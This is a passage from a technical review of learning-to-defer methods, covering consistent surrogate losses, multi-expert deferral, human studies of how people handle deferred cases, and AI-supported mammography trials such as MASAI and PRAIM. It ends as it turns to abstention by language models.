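A neural network learns by adjusting its weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. An error count doesn't provide that direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer and deferral unchanged. The count stays flat until one of them changes, and then it jumps.

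The problem is hard even for linear models, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Without deferral, a standard technique, linear programming, quickly finds an error-free linear classifier if one exists. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the case where some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. They also wrote an exact search for the best pair, but it only works for moderately sized problems.

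Developers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the error count. A surrogate is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimizing it also minimizes the system loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Without this property, a developer could collect more data, train perfectly and still get the wrong deferral rule.

Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach of Madras and colleagues to many classes and showed that the extension is not consistent. In their test on small photographs, the resulting system never deferred. The classifier's loss on the training pictures fell to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so by the end of training, deferring would not have lowered the loss on any picture.

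### "Defer" as an extra class

The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed instead was the first consistent one for tasks with more than two classes. It treats "defer" as one more class. For K classes, the network computes K + 1 scores, which softmax turns into outputs q. The loss on a training case is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] × log q_defer.

The first term falls as the network gives more weight to the right answer. The second term applies only if the expert got the case right, and it falls as the network gives more weight to deferring. In use, the system defers if q_defer is at least as large as the highest of the other K numbers.

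To see why this leads to the best rule, imagine many cases that look identical to the model. Class k is the right answer in a share p_k of them, and the expert is right in a share a. Over all these cases, class k gets a training weight of p_k and "defer" gets a weight of a, for a total of 1 + a. The loss is lowest when the network's outputs are proportional to the weights:

q_k = p_k/(1 + a) and q_defer = a/(1 + a).

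The denominators are the same, so comparing the outputs amounts to comparing p with a. For the three types of case above, a perfectly trained network would give:

| Type | Output for the best guess | Output for "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95/1.90 = 0.500 | 0.90/1.90 = 0.474 | answer |
| B | 0.70/1.95 = 0.359 | 0.95/1.95 = 0.487 | defer |
| C | 0.60/1.50 = 0.400 | 0.50/1.50 = 0.333 | answer |

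Mozannar and Sontag tested the loss with human answers from CIFAR10H, which has about 50 crowd workers' labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For the expert's answer on each photograph, they drew one of these labels at random. They compared joint training with a simpler method that trains a classifier, separately trains a predictor of the expert's errors, and defers when the expert seems more likely to be right than the classifier.

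| System | Accuracy | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Separate training | 95.1% | 20.5% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48.3% |

The jointly trained system made about one fewer error per 100 pictures than the annotators and 1.2 fewer than the separately trained system. But it deferred 28 more pictures per 100 than the separately trained system did, or about 23 for each error avoided. If an annotator's time on one picture counted for more than about 4% as much as an error, the separately trained system would have the lower system loss, although a developer who knew that weight in advance could have allowed for it in both systems.

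A gain in accuracy can also hide a loss of fairness. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets and a simulated expert to measure how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as hateful or offensive when they were in African-American English. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. It rose to 0.45 when the separately trained system combined the two, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. Auditing the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed the larger gap, because it depends on which tweets the system passes to the expert.

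### Estimates of expert accuracy above 100%

Someone who has to decide whether a fee is worth paying, or how carefully to check the expert's answer, needs an estimate of a itself. Rearranging the formula for q_defer gives

a = q_defer/(1 − q_defer).

At the exact minimum of the loss, q_defer is at most one half. But a network trained on real data never reaches that minimum, and the softmax function allows any value up to 1. If q_defer is 0.6, the formula estimates the expert's accuracy as 150%.

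Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photograph and guessed on the other five. The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test pictures. A user who saw these values capped at 100% would think that deferring carried no risk, when the expert had at least a one in four chance of being wrong.

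They repaired this by replacing the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) and scores s, the loss on a case is

φ(s_y) + Σ φ(−s_k) + φ(s_defer) if the expert is right, or
φ(s_y) + Σ φ(−s_k) + φ(−s_defer) if the expert is wrong,

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. The "defer" score now has only one job, predicting whether the expert is right. The estimate of a is 1/(1 + e^(−s_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1, and Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too.

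In the simulation with photographs, estimates of the expert's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the old estimates after they were capped. Overall accuracy was at least competitive with that of the older loss on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. However, the class outputs no longer add up to 1, so only the probability of the top class is usable.

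### Models that can't learn everything

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any function. A real model has limited capacity, and it may do best by ignoring the cases the expert handles well and learning the others well. Mozannar and Sontag's loss discourages this. Suppose the expert is always right on one kind of case and the network defers with q_defer = 0.99. The system makes no errors on these cases, but q_y is at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6. The loss would be only 1.4 if the network split its output evenly between deferring and the right answer. Training therefore keeps pushing the network to learn cases it could safely leave to the expert.

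Mozannar and Sontag had partly anticipated the problem. Their method includes an optional weight on the first term of the loss for cases the expert gets right. In 200 simulated trials with linear models, setting that weight to zero made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, while weights of 0.5 and 1 gave no advantage. But Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is provably consistent only when the weight is 1.

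A second condition, realizable consistency, covers models with limited capacity. It applies when some model in the chosen family, together with its deferral rule, makes no system errors at all. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimizing it within that family always leads to an error-free system. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the earlier losses could miss such a system even when it existed, and proposed this one:

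−2 log(q_y + 1[m = y] × q_defer).

When the expert is right, the loss falls to zero if the network gives all its weight to the right answer, to deferring, or to any mixture of the two. The network therefore no longer has to learn cases that the expert will handle. But Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent, so they did not know whether it would lead to the best rule on noisy data, where even the best system makes some errors.

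Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They also derived a wider family of losses,

c × Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) × Ψ(q_y + q_defer),

where c is the cost of deferring the case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Ψ is a function that does not increase as its input grows. With Ψ(t) = −log t and no fee, this is half the 2023 loss. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, both kinds of consistency hold for any such cost, including one that adds a fee to the expert's errors. In that version the loss equals 1 − q_y − (1 − c) × q_defer, which is the expected system loss if the system chose at random among its K + 1 options with probabilities q.

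Few real tasks allow a system that makes no errors, so realizable consistency is best treated as a minimum standard. Neither kind of consistency guarantees much about a partly trained network. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that if the average of one common surrogate is within u of its minimum, the system loss is within 2√(Cu) of its own minimum, where C is the highest possible cost. If C is 1, this bound guarantees a system loss within one percentage point of the minimum only when the surrogate's average is within 0.000025 of its minimum. Networks often do better than this worst case, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

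### Fees and training

A fee only adds a margin of h to the best rule, but its effect on training can be much larger. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option gets a training weight equal to the highest cost on that case minus the option's own cost. Consider a task with 100 classes, a fee of 0.05 and a case the expert gets wrong:

| Option | Cost | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
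| Right class | 0 | 1.05 |
| Each of 99 wrong classes | 1 | 0.05 |
| Defer | 1.05 | 0 |

The wrong classes together get a weight of 4.95, more than four-fifths of the total. The right class still has the largest single weight, so the loss remains consistent, but the weight on the wrong classes makes the right one harder for the network to identify. The resulting classifier underfits, meaning it fails to learn patterns it has the capacity to learn. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace the discovery of this underfitting to 2022 work by Harikrishna Narasimhan and colleagues, who proposed correcting the deferral rule after training.

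Another remedy is to leave the fee out of training. The system estimates how likely the model and the expert are to be right, and subtracts the fee only when deciding whether to defer. A hospital can then change the fee without retraining, but the decisions depend on good estimates of expert accuracy, which Verma and Nalisnick's repair was meant to provide.

### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule is to find the one most likely to be right on the case and defer if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. Adding experts can never make this rule less accurate, because the system can ignore any who don't help. In practice, though, Liu and colleagues found that adding experts often made trained systems worse, even with no fees.

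The cause is the way the standard loss extends the "extra class" idea. It adds one "defer" class per expert and gives weight to every expert who got the case right. The output for class k is then p_k/(1 + S), where p_k is the probability of that class and S is the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the right class has a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely class 0.3. With one expert who is 80% accurate, the two outputs are 0.39 and 0.17. With 20 such experts, they shrink to 0.041 and 0.018. A network trained on limited data can easily confuse two numbers that close together.

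Liu and colleagues' solution gives weight to only one expert per training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The total weight therefore never exceeds 2, however large the pool. They proved the method is consistent under a condition that roughly requires the best expert to add the most to the chance that somebody in the pool is right.

They tested it first on ImageNet photographs with simulated specialists, each best at recognising a few dog breeds. Going from 4 specialists to 20 raised the standard system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, while the new method's fell from 42.1% to 41.3%. With the one-vs-all loss, the standard system's error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%, while the new method's stayed at about 42%.

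Two other image collections, MiceBone and Chaoyang, came with labels from human experts. With eight experts, the results were:

| Dataset and type of loss | Error, standard method | Error, new method | Deferred, standard method | Deferred, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, softmax | 16.7% | 13.4% | 56% | 39% |
| MiceBone, one-vs-all | 16.7% | 13.0% | 42% | 40% |
| Chaoyang, softmax | 3.4% | 2.0% | 59% | 49% |
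| Chaoyang, one-vs-all | 2.5% | 1.0% | 87% | 80% |

The new method made fewer errors and needed less human work in all four comparisons. It did not fully solve the problem, because its softmax version on Chaoyang was still less accurate with eight experts (2.0% errors) than with two (1.2%). The figures are averages of only three runs, and they compare the method with another way of training, not with the experts working alone. In the last row, people still answered four out of five cases.

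A deferral system can be highly accurate even when its own model has learned almost nothing. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares several losses on CIFAR10H, using answers from real annotators. One published loss produced a system that deferred every picture. The system was about 95% accurate, entirely because of the annotators, while its own classifier was right at most 11.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper proposes estimating the class probabilities and each expert's usefulness separately, so that adding experts does not interfere with learning the classes. Any report of a deferral system's accuracy therefore needs to include the share of cases it deferred and the accuracy of the experts alone.

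### Fixed models and purchased advice

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together isn't always possible. A large language model, for example, may be too expensive to retrain or may belong to another company. In two-stage deferral, the predictors are fixed and the developer trains only the rule that chooses among them. The rule can still learn each predictor's strengths, but the predictors can't be trained to specialize in cases the others tend to get wrong. Mao and colleagues add that the two-stage losses proposed in 2023 meet both consistency conditions when the penalty for deferring is constant, but not realizable consistency when the penalty depends on whether the expert is right.

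A two-stage rule can also send nearly every case to a few experts. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses this problem in settings where the rule has few examples of the other experts being the better choice. If the experts are people, those few may also run out of time. Mozannar and colleagues account for this by capping the share of cases the system may defer. In the example with three types of case, a system capped at 10 deferrals would defer half of type B, and the expected number of right answers would be 85.5.

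Montreuil and colleagues extended the two-stage problem in 2026 to routers that choose both the expert and the advice that the expert sees. Advice here means extra information with its own fee, such as a retrieved document or a customer's payment history. The router has to choose before it sees the advice. In this invented example, advice costs 0.04 and the specialist costs 0.05:

| Choice | Expected error | Fees | Total |
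|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Generalist with advice | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Specialist | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Specialist with advice | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The specialist is the better choice without advice, but the generalist with advice is the best choice overall. A router that picked the expert first and then the advice would pick the specialist and miss the best combination.

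A natural way to train such a router is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice. Montreuil and colleagues proved that this can fail even with unlimited data. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with one standard loss function, training scores each expert by 2√(penalty without advice × penalty with advice), which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The router picks the second expert, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes its high penalty with advice, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

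Their own method uses one expert without advice as a reference, whose answers are available for every training case. For each other choice, it estimates one error rate for cases the reference gets right and another for cases the reference gets wrong. If a choice fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference fails on 20% of all cases, the choice's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Training cases without the expensive advice still help, because they improve the estimate of how often the reference fails. The router includes the fees only at the end, when it compares totals.

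The measured gains were small. On a fact-checking task, at one level of fees, the method's average loss including fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a router that treats every pair of expert and advice as a separate class. On a fraud task, the losses were 0.253 and 0.258. Both comparisons used development data, which the researchers also used to choose some settings, so results on fresh data could differ. The experts were all language models or other trained classifiers. The mathematics doesn't require a human expert, so a system that defers well may just be passing work to a more expensive model.

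Other recent work studies systems that keep learning while they defer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose availability and skill change over time, so a deferral rule learned earlier may be out of date. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system learns the right answer to every case afterwards but must pay to see an expert's answer. It can therefore always track its own accuracy, but if it stops consulting an expert, it cannot find out whether that expert has improved. Consulting an expert also doesn't commit the system to the expert's answer, which it may correct.

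### Where the expert's answers come from

All these methods require information about how often the expert is right on different kinds of case. Each training example usually contains the case, the right answer and the expert's answer, and the two answers must come from different sources. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the agreement of three or more radiologists as the right answer and another radiologist's reading as the expert's answer. This requires at least four readings per scan, and deferring to a new radiologist with different weaknesses would require new data.

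Several researchers have tried to use fewer expert labels. In the CIFAR10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 pictures. They trained a network on those to predict when the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in labels for the other 50,000. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates labels for each expert from even fewer past decisions, only 20 in the most extreme test. But its ten experts were synthetic and each was always right on certain classes, a pattern much easier to infer from 20 examples than a real doctor's behaviour would be.

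Most studies in this field simulate their experts. No exact count seems to exist, but *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) reports that "most authors" create expert answers by adding errors to the correct labels, because large public datasets with several experts are scarce. Madras and colleagues simulated all their experts, as did Verma and Nalisnick. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels in one experiment and synthetic experts in the others, and Liu and colleagues used human labels on two of their four datasets.

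*FiFAR* (2023), which describes a fraud-detection dataset built for research on deferral, criticises the two common ways of simulating an expert. The first is to train a second network as the expert. If it uses the same algorithm as the main model, the two may agree more often than a model and a person would, which reduces the potential benefit of deferring. The second is to make the expert perfect on some classes and random on the rest. A deferral rule then only has to recognise the class, whereas human errors tend to depend on how hard the individual case is. *FiFAR* simulates experts whose errors depend on the features of each case. This is more realistic, but it still isn't evidence about people.

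Human labels also bring problems. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses pictures labelled by 30 annotators each, takes the majority answer as correct and picks one of the 30 at random as the expert. The expert's own answer therefore counts towards the majority, and a mistake that most annotators share is treated as correct. The annotators also worked through ordinary pictures at their own pace, and a person who receives only the cases that a machine has handed over may answer them differently.

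## What people do with the cases they are handed (from 2021)

Developers estimate an expert's accuracy from answers that people gave before the deferral rule existed, usually on an ordinary mix of cases. If people become less accurate once a model chooses their cases, that estimate is too high. In the earlier example with three types of case, deferring type B raised right answers from 83 to 88 in 100. If the expert's accuracy on those cases fell from 95% to 85% once the rule was in use, the total would be 86, and if it fell to 70%, deferring would gain nothing.

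### Whether to tell people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested the assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model removes the empty pictures, and a deferral rule sends a person those whose scores fall in an uncertain middle range.

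The researchers recruited 198 people online and asked them to judge whether each of 80 pictures contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. The researchers did not tell them that the model had deferred on all 80.

| Message shown with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
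| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers report.)

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a hard picture and concentrated more, but the researchers did not record how long anyone looked.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. With the prediction alone, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model had got right but fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. The harm was larger than the benefit because pictures that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model. Participants were already right more often where the model was right, so a correct prediction could improve their accuracy less. They also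 followed the model more when they were unsure.

The size of the harm depends on how the researchers chose the 80 pictures. They picked them so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred in testing. At that rate, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by less than one point instead of about two. The message about deferral seems the safer choice, although Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over to other tasks.

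### When a model withholds part of its advice

The message had a less welcome effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. A clinician therefore makes three decisions per patient, and a model can give advice on two of them and abstain on the third.

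Every clinician judged three patients unaided and then six with a model's help. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of its predictions or only some, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". No working deferral rule made this choice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect rule. They then compared decisions on the conditions for which the rule would withhold the prediction:

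| | Accuracy | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment, not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld, with the message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so the third row's gain in overall accuracy over the second understates the remaining problem.

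Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. They may also have thought more about the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so training may explain some of the difference. The unaided cases always came first in a 20-minute online survey, so waning attention could have added to the errors on later cases.

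Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew about a deferral with people who judged similar pictures without knowing. Jabbour and colleagues compared partial advice with no model at all. Withholding everything may therefore be safer than withholding a single item from a list, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

### A queue with too much of one kind

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three standard methods on chest X-rays, using training data in which 3.2% of scans showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all scans, they handed over 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test scans as in the training scans, it would appear in about 12% to 16% of the deferred scans, four to five times its usual share.

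The researchers then tested how such a shift affects people, using a task that needs no expertise. They paid volunteers to sort 150 galaxy pictures, all deferred by one of the methods, into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and analysed the answers of 226 volunteers. One group saw equal numbers of each kind. In the other groups, 90% of the pictures were of one kind, drawn from the same pool. The volunteers were not told the proportions and received no feedback.

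| Mix of pictures | Smooth galaxies sorted correctly | Non-smooth galaxies sorted correctly | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common and better on the rare kind. The average of the two middle columns hardly changes from row to row, so participants could tell galaxies apart about equally well in every group, but they gave the rare answer more readily when one kind was rare. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called only about 57% of all the galaxies smooth, whereas the half-and-half group's accuracy would imply 67%. Giving the rare answer more often lowered overall accuracy because that answer was usually wrong.

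Psychologists have more often found the opposite error, in which people are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. They have documented it among airport screeners and in mammography. Pesenti and colleagues compare their participants to students who start to doubt an answer that keeps coming up in a multiple-choice test. As evidence, they report that participants in the lopsided groups were more often wrong when they switched answers after a long run. But this pattern would appear even without such doubt, because a long run usually consists of the common answer, and switching then means giving the rare one, which is usually wrong. The shift in accuracy is well supported, but its cause is still unsettled.

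Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the mix may be uneven, or building its effect into the deferral rule, but they tested neither remedy. The volunteers seem to have expected equal numbers. Radiologists in a screening programme may not, because they already know that nearly all their patients are healthy.

### From old records to working clinics

Most clinical claims for deferral come from retrospective simulation, in which researchers apply a deferral rule to cases that clinicians have already judged and record whose answer would have stood. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, uses a diagnostic model's confidence scores to choose between the model and the clinician. Its developers evaluated it on past cases, so no clinician received a case from it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model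 and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading liver scarring that would have reduced the number of assessments radiologists made by 74% to 92% in its test sets. These simulations can't measure whether deferral changes how clinicians behave, because the clinicians' answers were recorded before the rule was applied.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, applied the idea to mammograms and called it decision referral. The software classifies a mammogram as normal or suspicious when its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. On past mammograms, the combination did better than either the software or the radiologists alone.

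Two large studies have since used such software in working screening programmes. In both countries, two radiologists normally read every woman's mammogram and recall her for further tests if they still suspect cancer after discussing it together.

The German study, PRAIM, used a commercial version of Leibig's approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" feature showed an alert if a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination. In the AI group, at least one of them used the software, and for more than half of the women in that group only one did.

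The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but turned on the software's marks on the image only at the end of their own reading.

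The third row below is a simulation by Eisemann and colleagues in which nobody reads the examinations tagged as normal.

| | Who read the images | Cancers found | False alarms | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, or two for high scores | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 | 772 women, against 765 | 44% fewer |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists for everyone | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 37.4 recalls per 1,000, against 38.3 | No reduction |
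| PRAIM, simulated | Two radiologists for the 43% not tagged normal | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 32.6 recalls per 1,000, against 38.3 | 57% fewer |

Neither programme deferred in the strict sense, because the software never made the final decision. MASAI used it to sort examinations by how many people should read them, and PRAIM used it to label them. Only the simulated row describes deferral, and it reuses existing readings from radiologists who were seeing the full mix of cases.

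MASAI's figures are stronger evidence than PRAIM's because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening. In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis, reweighting the groups to correct for who read each examination and how the software had tagged it. The result held up under several alternative methods. The research team included employees of Vara, which makes the software.

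Detecting more cancers is less useful if the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so MASAI's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

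ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. But it amounts to 82 cases against 93, and the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by the margin set in advance, and did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every examination.

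*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software in Britain. In a simulation on past mammograms, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the software alongside live screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that they had to reset the thresholds. A deferral rule with an outdated threshold would send readers a different number of cases than planned.

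### Hard cases, rare cancers and limited time

When a model handles the easy cases, people are left with the harder ones. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti pictures were individually right about 96% of the time across the data used to tune the deferral rule, while participants in the experiment were right on about 60% of the deferred pictures. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, since the researchers deliberately included many pictures the model got wrong and the participants were not the original volunteers. Still, the 96% figure would greatly overestimate accuracy on the deferred pictures. A learned deferral rule can avoid this error by estimating how accurate people are on each kind of case.

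Such a rule would still not account for any change caused by the queue itself. In the clinicians' survey, average difficulty ratings on a four-point scale rose only slightly, from 1.17 without a model to 1.27 when predictions were withheld. Pesenti and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues in which people who received deferred cases felt more capable and more satisfied than people who received random ones. So a queue of hard cases doesn't necessarily discourage people, at least in a short experiment.

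Prevalence would change sharply in breast screening if radiologists no longer read the examinations tagged as normal. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 1,679 cancers among 260,739 women, and only 20 of those cancers were in tagged examinations. Removing the tagged examinations would raise the rate of detectable cancer in the radiologists' queue from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. The research on rare targets suggests that they might then miss fewer cancers and perhaps raise more false alarms, but PRAIM's simulation doesn't account for either effect.

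MASAI's designers tried to use the effect of prevalence. They showed readers the risk scores partly to make them slower to recall women in the low-risk group and quicker to suspect cancer in the high-risk group. This is close to the remedy that Pesenti and colleagues propose. The overall results are encouraging, but the trial introduced the scores, the image marks and the change to single reading together, so it can't show how much the scores contributed.

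The share of time saved may also be smaller than the share of cases removed. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, dropping 57% of the examinations would save only about 43% of the reading time. Bondi and colleagues estimate that, with their system, people would need at most 3 hours a month for the deferred pictures, compared with 302 for all of them. The 302 hours allow ten seconds for every picture, although the researchers put an easy one at about one second. If easy pictures take one second each, checking everything would take roughly 33 hours, and the saving would still be large but only a tenth of the estimate.

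Designers can limit how many cases a deferral rule sends to people. Bondi and colleagues set the limit at 1% of pictures and chose the range of scores that gave the highest accuracy within it. A better rule can also perform equally well with fewer deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. In a test on past chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, this method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

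Capping the share of cases sent to reviewers does not limit the hours they spend, since hard cases take longer and may arrive in bursts. None of the experiments with people let a backlog build up or put reviewers under increasing time pressure. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over 150 pictures, but they had chosen that number to avoid tiring anyone. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time and cites other recent work on deferral rules that allow for fatigue. Such rules need evidence about how quickly real reviewers tire, which the studies described here do not provide.

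### Trust and practice

When a model answers instead of deferring, people may trust its answer too much. The Serengeti and clinical experiments both found that people followed wrong predictions they were shown. Radiologists in the screening studies were less inclined to follow the model. MASAI's readers were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. In PRAIM, radiologists changed their assessment after fewer than half of the safety-net alerts they saw (1,077 of 2,233). The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

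Radiologists may find it harder to disagree with a reassuring label than with an alarm. Among examinations tagged as normal in PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. This pattern is what we would see if radiologists relied on the tag, but the counts are small and unadjusted. Recalls of these women were also slightly more common in the AI group (1.2% compared with 1.1%), whereas blind trust in the tag would be expected to reduce them. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that using the normal tag to reduce unnecessary recalls may exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

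Under full deferral, the software's decision on these women would be final. The simulation counts the 20 cancers as missed and still finds more cancers than ordinary screening, because the safety net catches others. It can't count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those will appear only in follow-up, which Eisemann and colleagues planned for two to three years after screening.

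Radiologists who no longer read routine cases might also lose some of their skill at reading difficult ones. None of these experiments or screening studies measured this. MASAI was poorly suited to detect it because its radiologists kept practising without the software. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read AI-supported or ordinary examinations. They may instead have become better at using the software. Detection was 20% higher with AI support in the trial's interim analysis and 29% higher in the full trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the interim difference was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers were learning to work with the software and coming to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase from 20% to 29%.

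Radiologists could lose a considerable amount of routine work. Most of MASAI's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. If a programme cut readings by 44% and kept all its staff, a radiologist's 5,000 readings would fall to 2,800, and under full deferral few of those would be plainly normal. A clinic could also give each reader a random sample of the cases the model keeps. That would give readers ordinary cases to practise on and reveal some of the model's mistakes, but it would use up part of the time that deferral was meant to save.

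## Whether language models know when they are wrong (from 2022)

The software in the screening studies chose between two labels. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities add up to 1. To apply Chow's rule to a language model, researchers first have to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

One difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in several ways, so the probability of a single reply can understate the model's confidence in the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "Paris, France" 15%. Its most likely reply has a probability of only 50%, although it gives the right answer 95% of the time.

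The question itself may also be at fault. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sort the questions that call for abstention into six kinds:

| Kind | Why a direct answer would be wrong | Example |
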